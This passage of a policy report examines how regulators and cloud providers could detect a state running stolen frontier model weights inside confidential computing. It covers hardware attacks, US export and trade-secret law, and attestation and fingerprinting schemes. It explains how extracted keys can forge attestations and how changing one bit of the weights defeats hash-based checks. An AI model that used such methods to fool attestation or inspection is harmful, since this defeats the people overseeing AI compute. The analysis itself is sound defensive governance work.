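It is also hard to know how long any attack will remain useful. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 have an extra check that stops the first step of their attack, and newer GPU servers mostly use processors later than Milan. TEE.fail works on recent processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain viable for the foreseeable future. But Intel and AMD could change their memory encryption in a later generation. An oversight system that relied on a flaw would then stop working first on the newest machines, which are the most attractive for running a frontier model.

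The danger to honest tenants is a stronger objection. A hospital that rents a confidential server relies on the same processors as the thief, so a provider able to open the thief's CVM could also open the hospital's. Preparing only the server assigned to a named suspect would limit the harm, but the provider would still have to keep the tools and any extracted keys from its own staff and outside attackers. Chuang and colleagues showed how much damage one key can do. They extracted a key from a single computer in Secret, a blockchain network that promises private transactions, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. This broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

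It is unclear whether such an inspection would be legal. The provider owns the server but not the tenant's data, and it has usually promised in its contract not to look at that data. Laws on interception and unauthorized access may also apply. A state with a warrant to search the server has a stronger legal position, but the warrant may not allow it to make the provider attack its own product or deceive a customer. The United States came close to settling a similar question in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case.

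The results might also be hard to use in court. The defense could argue that the inspection had altered the data, particularly if the device interfered with memory as Battering RAM does. This objection is weaker if the device only reads memory traffic. If the provider had used a forged attestation, the defense could point out that the provider was able to fake records of what ran on the machine. A match with the laboratory's weights would be strong evidence that someone had a stolen model, but the prosecution would still have to show that the copy came from this tenant's server.

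An intelligence agency might not care about any of this, because it may only need to be confident of what it has found. KU Leuven lists large-scale government surveillance and data-center maintenance staff as possible sources of such attacks, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. An agency could therefore learn of a stolen model without the provider knowing. But it could hardly tell a court or regulator how it knew, so this would not be lawful oversight.

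### How the same flaws damage oversight

Breaking the hardware's protection harms oversight as well as secrecy. Suppose a regulator requires tenants to prove by attestation that they are running an approved model. The proof can be trusted only if nobody else can produce the hardware's signature. Someone with an extracted key can sign a report that lists approved software while running something else.

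The forger doesn't need physical access to the rented server. If the regulator accepts reports from every genuine chip, one vulnerable processor anywhere could be enough, because the forger can use its extracted key to sign reports for any computer. The maker can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after learning of the compromise.

The two uses of a flaw also conflict, because a provider that wants to inspect tenants would like the makers to leave it open, while a regulator that relies on attestation needs them to fix it. A government that encouraged providers to collect attacks that exploit these flaws would weaken any of its rules that depend on attestation. Repairing the flaws seems the better choice for oversight that is meant to last.

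### Tying a machine to a known owner

Since nobody can quickly repair the processors, researchers have proposed checking where a processor is or who has it. Ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a chip is in Google's data center or on an attacker's desk.

Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud adds evidence from a second piece of hardware, the trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM, often a separate chip on the motherboard, records what a computer loads at startup and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. A verifier gets one report from the processor and another from the TPM or a virtual version of it, and checks that their startup measurements match. If they do, and the certificates are valid, both reports should come from the same machine at that provider. The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. The method needs registers for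 measuring software after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP lacks.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does without the TPM and uses the identification number that each processor already has. It works as follows:

1. The organization that keeps the machine reads the number from a document signed by the processor's maker.
2. It issues a certificate stating that this processor belongs to it.
3. A verifier checks the normal attestation and then compares the number there with the one in the certificate.

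An attestation key stolen from another processor fails the last step, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the number of the chip it came from. The organization can also withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the maker if a machine is sold or compromised. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time on TDX. Getting a signed report from a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds.

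Other versions of the idea exist. Intel has proposed ownership certificates for its own processors, and AMD can issue signing keys tied to a particular cloud company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. New entries need physical or technical proof and a majority vote. This slows registration but prevents any single organization from deciding whom to trust.

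These schemes mainly help people who don't know who has the hardware. A hospital that buys from a small reseller could check that its CVM really runs at a large cloud company. So could the users of an online service, who have no contract with the host. An overseer could accept attestations only from processors at providers it knows, and reject those signed with a key from a chip in someone's laboratory. The schemes cover processors, but they would also help indirectly with GPUs, because trustworthy software in a CVM can check its own GPU.

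The provider's certificates give a tenant no protection from the provider itself. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a trusted third party, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. A provider could therefore still inspect a server it had certified, although doing so would break the assurance that gives the certificate its value. An overseer also has to rely on the provider, because a provider working with the thief can issue a valid certificate for a processor whose key the thief already has.

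## What export and cloud law requires the provider to know

A provider that leaves its tenants' confidential computing protection intact has to judge them by what it can learn from outside the machine. The law determines how hard it must try to find out, and US law on this changed in November 2026. The change also affects clouds in other countries, because US export rules apply to NVIDIA's chips abroad.

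### From free renting to a license

For years, US export controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through a cloud fell outside its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country.

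BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts large customers' remote access to advanced AI chips. This interim final rule, which adds section 744.24 to the export regulations, has applied since its publication on November 19, 2026, but BIS is still taking comments and may revise it. A company now needs a license to export advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. The same applies to moving the chips from one foreign country to another, or to a new user or use within the same foreign country.

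This section applies to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A state that is not on the list could rent any amount without triggering this section.

The license formally concerns the chips rather than the rental, so Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position without completely overturning it. But if a data center starts to serve such customers on a large scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

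The section does not seem to cover chips that have never left the United States, because the regulations define an in-country transfer as a transfer within a foreign country.

### How much a tenant can rent below the threshold

The rule measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12,000,000. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

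TPP of one GPU = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

GPUs at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A customer with 757 of these GPUs would be just under the threshold. A server with eight of them has a TPP of 126,656, or about 1% of the threshold. The table extends the calculation to newer hardware, using NVIDIA's published speeds.

| GPU | Approximate TPP per GPU | GPUs allowed without a license | Share of the threshold |
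|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1% for a server of eight |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.4% for a server of eight |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 3.6% for a server of eight |
| Vera Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 60–85 | 84–120% for a rack of 72 |

The range for Vera Rubin arises because NVIDIA gives one speed for training and a higher one for inference.

A trillion-weight model fits on one or a few servers, so private use of a stolen model would be far below the threshold except on the newest racks. Ten H200 servers would reach only about 11% of the threshold. Section 744.24 alone would not require a license even if a Chinese company rented those servers under its real name.

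BIS says it wants to keep listed countries from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The threshold is better suited to training, which takes far more GPUs than running a model. BIS also mentions "algorithmic theft", but as something an advanced model could help a state do. In explaining the rule's purpose, BIS doesn't discuss a state that has already stolen a model.

BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined, because it refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies". If it applies to all customers combined, one extra server could take a busy data center over the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit, and expects the industry to comment on how this works.

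The rules for owning chips are much stricter than for renting them. Guidance from May 31, 2026 confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies from listed countries need a license to receive advanced chips (CM Trade Law, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore need a license to receive a single H200, but could rent hundreds in someone else's data center without a license.

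### Finding out who the customer is

BIS expects data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Confidential mode does not hinder these checks because it hides no account details.

The hard part is establishing whether the customer is who it claims to be. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a host that rents to a reseller must also consider the reseller's customers. Ownership can be unclear even for physical goods. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on NVIDIA chips.

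BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) adds a second set of customer checks. It allows case-by-case licenses for selling chips such as the H200 to China, on the condition that the recipient uses rigorous "Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. These checks would do little against a state that had stolen a model, because the company doing the screening would be in China and might have to turn away its own government.

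In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. The identity requirement had no threshold comparable to 12,000,000 TPP, so a foreign tenant with one server would normally have had to identify itself. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist in cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

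Even under that rule, the provider would have learned who its customer was, but not which model the customer was running. The reports were about training, which a thief who only runs a stolen model does not do.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access directly, instead of through the export and transfer of chips as it must now. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill. If it became law, BIS would still have to decide which kinds of access need a license, and it could set a much lower threshold than the present one.

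### What counts as knowledge

A provider that rents out too much computing power to a listed-country customer breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the facts. Since 1996, the export regulations have defined knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted by Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University's law school. The government can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

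It is less clear whether carelessness counts as knowledge. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold a company responsible for something it should have realized. The older wording is still in place, but under it "reason to know" is a form of knowledge, so a provider can't safely rely on inattention as a defense.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, says a company should first check for "red flags", or suspicious circumstances. If there are none, it can generally rely on what the customer says without investigating further. If there are, it has to ask questions. The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what they want the product for. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding unwelcome information as a reason for a harsher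 penalty.

Confidential mode is no defense to a violation of section 744.24. Whether a license is necessary depends on who owns the customer and the amount of computing power, and the provider can learn both without seeing the workload.

Facts that could be learned only from inside the machine are a harder case. A provider that offers confidential mode to everyone as a security feature has a good answer to the charge of self-blinding, because it would not normally have read its tenants' memory and so has not cut off information it used to receive. Its position would be much worse if an employee suspected that a customer was acting for a foreign intelligence service and moved the account to confidential mode so that nobody would find out.

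The US Supreme Court set a similar standard in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). It held that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, which met both conditions. The export definition may be easier to meet, because awareness of a high probability is enough, and deliberate avoidance is only one way to prove that awareness.

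A cloud provider with a private tenant is in much the same position as a bank, which sees payments but not the goods. According to the law firm MassPoint, BIS has accepted in guidance that banks usually know less than exporters do, but they may not rely on a customer's assurances that they have reason to know are false. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that BIS can attribute knowledge to a bank that proceeds despite red flags. A cloud provider would probably not have to know what the tenant computes, but it could not ignore payments from an unrelated company or an owner who seems to be hiding.

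No court appears to have ruled on a case in which confidential computing hid the relevant facts. A willful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach at least twice the value of the transaction.

The standard punishes companies that ignore what they know, but it also gives them little reason to learn more than they have to. A provider that measured the power draw of every server would gain evidence, but also many false alarms that it would have to investigate or explain away. Its lawyers might well advise against installing the meters. An overseer who wants such measurements would probably have to require them, or protect providers that collect them in good faith.

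### Where the workload does matter

Section 744.24 makes one exception based on what the customer is computing, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of GPUs abroad for this purpose without a license.

In confidential mode, the host can't check that the machines run a recommender. It would have to rely on the contract and on whether the customer's business makes the claim believable. Power measurements would help only a little, because recommenders and chatbots both perform inference. BIS might therefore reasonably expect the host to ask more questions when a large customer claims the exemption and also insists on confidential mode.

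Older controls depend on the purpose of the work and apply at any TPP. They restrict support for weapons of mass destruction and for military intelligence in listed countries. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) warned that giving parties from those countries access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable both. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a company that sells chips to a foreign cloud provider may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the provider will train a model for such a use. An activity can need a license even if it involves no specially controlled item. The law firm Hughes Hubbard connects the statement to the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge and sees it as preparation for more enforcement on that basis.

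These controls fit the case of a state running a stolen model better than the November rule does, because the state's intelligence services would be obvious users. The 2025 statement is about training, but the controls behind it also cover other kinds of support, so they could apply to a single server. The provider would have to know something about the purpose, though, and with a private tenant it could learn this from little besides the customer's identity or a tip.

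### The law on the stolen weights

US export law briefly had a category for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered only the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removed ECCN 4E091 from the regulations.

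Classification under ECCN 4E091 could have affected people other than the thief who handled a stolen model's weights, even though a state that steals a model will not apply for an export license. A separate provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to store, use or service an item when they know that someone has exported it in violation of the rules. If ECCN 4E091 had been in force, this provision would probably have applied to a provider that kept serving a tenant after learning that the weights had left the country illegally.

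The export regulations now strictly control the chips that run frontier models but have no specific control on the models. Weights may still fall under the general rules for unlisted technology, but those rarely require a license unless the destination, user or purpose is restricted.

Trade-secret law is a better fit. Weights qualify as a trade secret if they are valuable because others don't have them and the laboratory takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, or to receive or possess one knowing that it was stolen. The law can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or part of the offense took place in the United States. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage under the Act for taking files about the company's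 AI hardware and software.

A laboratory could also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which covers anyone who acquires, discloses or uses a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that it was stolen. A provider that only rents out a machine doesn't obviously "use" the weights on it. Unless someone had warned it that the weights were stolen, it would face little risk of liability, especially if it could not read them.

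If a laboratory wrote to the provider, named an account and included convincing evidence that the account was running its model, the provider could no longer say that it had no reason to suspect anything. Confidential mode would still keep the provider from checking, but it would have to decide whether to question the tenant, suspend the account or wait for a court order. A laboratory that suspects a theft can therefore make the provider more accountable under the law without any new technology, although it first has to know which provider to write to.

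The 2016 act also allows a court to seize property without notice in extraordinary cases, to stop a secret from spreading. Seizure is of limited use against a private tenant, because officers who disconnected the server would stop the model from running but would be left with only an encrypted file. A lawsuit against the foreign state itself would also face sovereign immunity, which protects states from most claims in other countries' courts.

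The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, punishes access to a computer without authorization. It plainly covers someone who breaks into a laboratory's network and copies the weights. Running the copy later on a rented machine is different, because the thief has permission to use that machine. The act would apply again if the thief used a stolen cloud account.

### Contracts and warrants

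A provider's contracts often limit what it may look at, whatever the law requires it to know. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, says the company will not access or use a customer's content except to provide its services or to comply with the law or a binding order. Terms like these don't prevent a provider from examining its own records of accounts, payments and power use. Providers also forbid illegal uses of their services and reserve the right to suspend accounts, so a well-founded suspicion of theft could justify cutting off a tenant.

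A warrant, like a contract, can't give the provider access that the hardware blocks. Under the Stored Communications Act, US authorities can use a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's stored content. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended this to data that a provider controls abroad, so an American company can't refuse merely because its server is in Singapore. If the customer uses confidential mode, however, the provider can hand over only encrypted files and its own business records. The Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption: it neither requires companies to be able to decrypt data nor forbids them to do so.

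A court could instead order the tenant to provide the key. This might work against a company with assets and staff in the country, which would face penalties for refusing, but it would work less well against a shell company.

### Hosts in Singapore and the European Union

A non-American provider in Singapore would have to follow two sets of rules. Section 744.24 applies to its NVIDIA chips wherever they are, and the November rule also requires a license to send new ones to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Customers with a US parent company are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Amazon's data centers in Singapore could therefore obtain chips more easily than a local competitor.

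Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies there to take them into account. But in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud under its own law, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips would end up. A cloud customer that lied about who owned it might face a similar charge, and prosecutors would not need to know what the customer had been computing.

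If a model were stolen, the laboratory would have to rely on a different part of Singapore's law, the duty of confidence that its courts have developed. In *I-Admin v. Hong Ying Ting* (2020), the Court of Appeal made such claims easier by requiring the defendant to prove that its conscience was clear once the claimant shows that the information was confidential and that the defendant had a duty to keep it so. This could help the laboratory against the tenant, but a host that never saw the weights and had no warning of the theft would have a strong defence.

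To search a server in Singapore, the United States would have to ask the Singaporean authorities for help, unless the host is an American company. But it has considerable economic leverage. Stan lists import restrictions, new licensing rules and trade blacklisting among the possible penalties for countries or companies involved in evasion. A provider that depends on new NVIDIA chips would have good reason to cooperate.

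EU law gives more protection to a host that can't see what its customers are doing. The Digital Services Act, which covers cloud hosting as well as social networks, generally shields a host from liability for illegal content its customers store, as long as the host doesn't actually know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. European providers can still be subject to US export rules, and a court could still order a provider to act against a particular customer. But a European regulator that wanted every provider to look for stolen models would probably need new legislation.

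## Having the customer prove what is running

In confidential mode, the provider cannot see what is running inside the CVM, even if it receives a warrant or a laboratory's complaint. But the tenant could prove one limited fact about its workload, without handing over the model, by sending a signed attestation report to the provider or a regulator.

Heim, Fist and colleagues described this idea early on in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They thought it unacceptable for providers to read customers' code and data as a routine check. Instead, a customer could use a TEE to prove, for example, which data it had trained a model on, while keeping everything else private. They noted that nobody had yet fully validated such techniques in production.

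Researchers have since built several prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Most of this work is meant to prove that a model has passed a test or that a service uses the model it advertises. Nobody appears to have used these designs to look for stolen weights, so they need some changes.

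### Disclosing a hash of the weights

In the simplest design, the tenant discloses a measurement of its software and a hash of its weights:

1. The verifier, in this case the provider or a regulator, sends the tenant a random number.
2. A loader that the verifier has approved decrypts the weights inside the CVM and hashes them.
3. The loader places the hash and the random number in the part of the attestation report that the CVM can fill in, and the processor signs the report.
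4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms from the measurement that the approved loader is running, and looks up the hash on a list of models.

The random number stops the tenant from submitting an old report. The verifier learns the hash and which loader is running, but not the weights, prompts or answers. If the tenant runs a public model, the hash identifies it, because anyone can hash the public file. The verifier would not recognize the hash of the hospital's adapted model unless the hospital had used the same model elsewhere.

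Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a working version with Intel TDX and an H100 in *PAL*M*. For each answer, their signed report covers hashes of the model, the question and the answer, along with the GPU's attestation. They designed it for cases where the party running the model might lie about it. The verifier gets its reference values from a trusted authority.

Hashing a model with 8 billion weights (15 gigabytes) took about 27 seconds, which roughly tripled the time needed to answer a single question. Over a session of 50 questions, all the extra steps together took 11% of the total time. At the same speed, hashing the assumed frontier model of 1,000 gigabytes would take about half an hour, but the loader needs to do this only once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights at startup and creates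 a signing key inside the TEE. The hardware attests the key once, and the system then uses it to sign all later statements.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trusted computer can certify that a program ran on a particular input, but not that the input is what someone claims it to be. Here, the signature proves that the loader hashed these weights, but whether that reveals a theft depends entirely on the list.

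### Why one changed bit defeats the list

Suppose a laboratory gives the regulator the SHA-256 hash of its stolen model file, which is 1,000 gigabytes. If someone changes one of the file's 8 trillion bits, so that the stored value of a single weight goes from 92 to 93, the model will behave almost exactly as before. But about half of the hash's 256 bits will change, and the new hash will have no recognizable connection to the old one.

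The regulator could try to list the altered versions too:

versions with one changed bit = 8 × 10¹²

space for their hashes = 8 × 10¹² × 32 bytes = 256 terabytes

Changing two bits gives about 3.2 × 10²⁵ possible versions, too many for any list. The hash also changes when someone rounds the weights to fewer bits, fine-tunes the model or saves it in another file format, even if they aren't trying to avoid a match. A match is therefore excellent evidence of an exact copy, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the customer isn't running a version of a listed model.

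A list of permitted models would stop the thief, because an altered copy of the stolen model would not be on it, but it would also stop the hospital, whose adapted model is not on the list either. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and companies' private versions appear in no catalog. Honest customers who were wrongly blocked would complain immediately, whereas nobody notices when a list of forbidden models fails to catch a stolen one.

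The hospital could get its model onto the list by proving where the model came from. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can attest that a fine-tuned model came from a particular original and training set, while disclosing only the hashes. Attestation slowed fine-tuning by at most about 2% in their tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for models rounded to fewer bits. A TEE produces the smaller version from the original and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes.

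This only works if the owner starts from a listed model and makes every change inside a TEE. A company that trained its own model last year has no such record. It could only claim that the model is its own work, and a thief could make the same claim.

### What a similarity test would need

To recognize an altered copy, a test has to compare the weights or a summary of them. It needs a similarity score that stays high after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, and a threshold above which two models count as related.

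He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce a whole model to eight numbers. Each layer of most current language models includes a table of weights known as the gate, which controls how strongly other signals pass through the layer. The method calculates the gate's 128 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies its input in different directions. It then summarizes them as

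f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. If all 128 are equal, f is 128. If one dominates, f is close to 1. The method averages f over eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, and the similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight averages. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Models compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained to follow instructions | 1.00 |
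| Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained further for programming | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy rounded to 4 bits | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B and a copy with 6 of its 32 layers removed | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy rounded to 8 bits | 0.91 |
| The most similar of 14 unrelated pairs | 0.23 |

These results come from only 29 pairs. On a larger set of 120, the test separated related from unrelated pairs less cleanly. With one threshold, it recognized 27 of the 30 related pairs (90%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%).

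If 200 honest tenants each ran a different model, a 4.44% error rate would produce about nine false alarms. The number would grow with the number of laboratories that supplied references. With five references and independent errors, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest model would be

1 − (1 − 0.0444)⁵ ≈ 20%

Eight numbers probably leave too much room for coincidence to justify cutting anyone off. A test with access to all the weights can do better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes how to calculate an exact p-value, which here is the probability that two independently trained models would look at least this similar. Its tests, run on all 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, identified every pair that shared an origin. They still worked when one of the models had been extensively fine-tuned.

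With exact p-values, an overseer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. If it acted only on p-values below 1 in 100,000, it would raise an average of 0.1 false alarms when checking 10,000 independently trained models. This guarantee depends on assumptions about the models' architecture and training, and the test requires the weights of both models.

Some weight-based tests are less dependable. *SELF* (2025) reports that two older measures failed to recognize some fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that their scores could drop after extensive fine-tuning. Deliberate changes to the weights can also make some tests give wrong results. Most of the models in He and colleagues' experiments had between 6 and 9 billion weights, so the error rates for a trillion-weight model are unknown.

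A high score also doesn't prove theft. The laboratory's own servers would match its reference, as would those of any company it had licensed to run the model, so the overseer needs a list of authorized users. The test would normally miss a distilled model, because such a model has its own weights.

### Inspection code inside the TEE

A similarity test needs both the tenant's weights and the laboratory's reference, and neither party would want to show its model to the other. Schnabl and colleagues faced a similar problem with safety tests. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass. In their design, both parties send their material, encrypted, to a TEE, which runs the audit and publishes only the result.

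An inspection for stolen weights could follow the same plan:

1. The regulator, the laboratories and representatives of cloud customers agree on the inspection code and publish it.
2. A TEE loads this code and creates an encryption key. Its attestation shows that the key belongs to the approved code.
3. The laboratory checks the attestation and sends its reference, encrypted for this TEE. The tenant does the same with its weights.
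4. The code compares the two in a sandbox, an isolated area from which it can't interfere with the rest of the TEE.
5. The TEE signs a yes or no, along with hashes of the inspection code, the reference and the tenant's weights.

The regulator learns the answer and the hashes. The tenant learns nothing about the reference, except perhaps that its own model matched. The laboratory learns nothing about an honest tenant's model, and the provider learns only whether the tenant passed. The rules should limit how often anyone can run the inspection, because each answer reveals a little about the reference.

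In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose much the same arrangement for countries that want to evaluate each other's models, in which a TEE runs only code both sides have approved. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The suspect here is also a state, so the overseer would need protection against forged attestations.

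Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, which used a TEE on Amazon's cloud without a GPU, ran a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect a version with confidential GPUs to be much cheaper. Either way, comparing weights should avoid most of this cost because it doesn't require the model to generate any text.

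### Publishing the software in a public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, lets outsiders examine the software directly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes how it works:

1. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a transparency log. This is a public record to which anyone can see additions, and in which nobody can change old entries unnoticed.
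2. A server attests to the software it has loaded.
3. The user's device compares the measurement with the log and sends data only if it finds a match.

Apple has also released a virtual research environment in which outsiders can test the company's claims.

A provider could ask its confidential tenants to use only software from such a log. Anyone could then examine the software but not the weights, so the log alone couldn't show whether a tenant is running a stolen model.

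The log would be more useful if the software also had to record a hash of any weights it loaded. Suppose a laboratory discovers in March that someone copied its model in January. Investigators could search the entries since January for the hash of the stolen file, and the tenant could not have removed any of them. This would still find only exact copies, but without the log there might be no record to search.

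Published code can still have faults, so someone has to read it and keep the list of approved versions up to date. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2025 IDC survey in which 84% of respondents named checking attestations as their main difficulty with confidential computing. Companies that write their own serving software may refuse to publish it. They could log only its hash and let an approved auditor read the code, but customers would have to trust the auditor.

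### Tying the check to the model in use

An audit is of little use if the tenant can load a different model afterwards, so the program that serves the model must run only the audited one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE that answers users' questions hashes the weights it receives and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash data only after it is in protected memory, so that nobody can swap the file on the disk between the check and its use.

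Both safeguards work only if the verifier has approved all the software in the CVM that could load a model. If the tenant can add its own programs, a report from the approved loader doesn't show what those programs do. This seriously restricts customers. The hospital could probably use a standard serving program, but a research company that rewrites its software every day could not. Even a routine security update changes the measurement, so the verifier has to approve the new version before tenants can install it.

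The check also has to cover every machine, because a tenant who accounts for nine of ten servers could still be running anything on the tenth. The provider knows how many servers each tenant rents and can compare this with the number of reports.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose doing the checking outside the tenant's software. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would sign "receipts" for what the AI chip had processed. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key.

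Guarantee processors could combine their receipts into broader statements that leave out the details. Petrie and colleagues give the example of proving that a group of chips did no AI work in a particular month, with idle time accounted for. Similarly, a tenant might prove that its eight GPUs had run only one model all month, and that this model had passed inspection, without the verifier having to approve every program the tenant used. The guarantee processor would still need a hash or a reference to recognize the model, because the computation does not show who owns the weights.

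Such hardware is some way off. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new chips, additions to existing ones, and changes to firmware or software alone. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than security circuits spread across a chip, but is also a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that researchers could probably design and test one version for existing chips in less than two years. As of early December 2026, no such product seems to be on the market.

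*Beyond Training* (2026) is fairly optimistic about designs that use today's TEEs. It rates attested inference as "near-term" and suggests that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years, because the obstacle is product decisions rather than missing technology. However, the rating covers only whether the commercial building blocks exist. The paper also assessed the mechanism in 12 combinations of adversary and situation, and found the protection adequate in two, partial in six and inadequate in one. The other three did not apply. Ansari is more cautious and thinks privacy-preserving verification is not yet good enough for governments to rely on. The more cautious view seems right when the aim is to catch a state.

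### Keeping the laboratory's reference safe

A full copy of the laboratory's weights is the most accurate reference, but also the most dangerous to distribute. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of frontier weights into a TEE on every suspicious server would create new opportunities to steal them in data centers the laboratory doesn't control.

The eight numbers from He and colleagues' method carry much less risk, because nobody could reconstruct a trillion weights from them, but they also produce more errors. An overseer could run the eight-number test on every confidential server and a full comparison only on the servers that the test flags. In the example with 200 honest tenants, about nine would need the full comparison. It could take place at one well-guarded site, to which the tenants would send their encrypted weights. If the error rates held for frontier models, the eight-number test would still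 miss about one stolen copy in ten.

Someone has to hold the references between inspections. If each laboratory keeps its own, thieves have no central store to target, but a laboratory can delay an inspection or refuse to take part. A regulator that keeps them all can act quickly, but its full copies of several frontier models would be an exceptional target for spies. A safer arrangement would be for the regulator to hold only the small fingerprints and for the laboratories to supply full weights when a tenant fails the first test.

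### The privacy objection

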